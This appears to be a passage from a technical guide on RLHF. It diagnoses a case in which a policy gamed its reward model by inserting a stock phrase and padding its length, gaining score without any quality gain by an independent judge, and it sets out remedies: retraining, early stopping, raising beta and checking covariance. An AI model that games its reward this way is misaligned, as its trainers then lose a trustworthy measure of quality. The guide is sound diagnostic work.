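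Next, the team deletes the phrase and rescores the responses, which lose 0.8 points on average. Among responses to the same prompt, each extra 100 tokens adds about 0.4 points. Between steps 200 and 300, the phrase became more common by 39 percentage points, worth 0.31 points of reward, and the average response grew by 190 tokens, worth 0.76. Together they account for 1.07 of the 1.3 points gained, though the two estimates may overlap. The judge's evaluations showed no corresponding improvement.

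The team then looks for the source of the error. In 40 training pairs, exactly one response contains the phrase, and that response is the chosen one in 31 of them. Only two held-out pairs contain the phrase, too few to affect accuracy. A reward model trained with another seed also scores responses 0.7 points lower without the phrase. The error therefore comes from the data, and an ensemble of reward models fine-tuned with different seeds would still have it.

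The two faults need separate remedies. The team halves the scores to restore the intended strength of beta. It also collects new comparisons from steps 100 to 300, including pairs that differ only in the opening, and retrains the reward model on the old and new data. It then restarts RL from the original policy. If the team needs a model immediately, it can release the checkpoint from step 100, which scores as well as step 200 with the judge and shows little of the habit.

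### When to retrain, stop or raise beta

Raising beta or shrinking the scores is the right first step when the policy is still improving as it moves away from its starting point, but moves too far too quickly. It helps to plot the independent score against KL divergence. If a run with a higher beta follows the same curve but stops earlier, as in the gold-model experiments of Gao and colleagues, the penalty hasn't made the reward model any better. Lambert also warns that a stronger penalty can require more training steps.

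Stopping earlier makes sense when the independent score has peaked, the best checkpoint is good enough, and new labels would cost more than the remaining gain is worth. The trainer should save checkpoints often and choose among them with a judge that had no part in the reward. One low measurement can be noise, so the trainer should confirm the decline with a second evaluation on new prompts before ending the run.

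Retraining is necessary when the fault appears at a low KL divergence or returns after a restart with a higher beta. A useful check is to measure the reward model's accuracy on about 400 new comparisons each of responses from the current policy and from the starting policy. At an accuracy near 70%, each estimate has a standard error of 2.3 points. If the reward model is clearly less accurate on the current responses while labelers agree about as often on both sets, the policy's responses have moved outside the distribution the reward model was trained on. If labelers also agree less on the current responses, those responses may just be harder to tell apart, and retraining will help less.

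Before restarting RL, the trainer can predict how the new reward model will first change the policy. Wang and colleagues recommend sampling about 16 responses to each of a few hundred prompts, scoring them with the old and new models, and computing how the difference between the two scores covaries with length, formatting, refusals and an independent quality score. With GRPO, the trainer should first divide each model's scores by their standard deviation within each prompt. A negative covariance with quality is a reason to reject the new model. A positive covariance favors the new model only for the start of the run, so the trainer should repeat the calculation on the policy's new responses at a later checkpoint.
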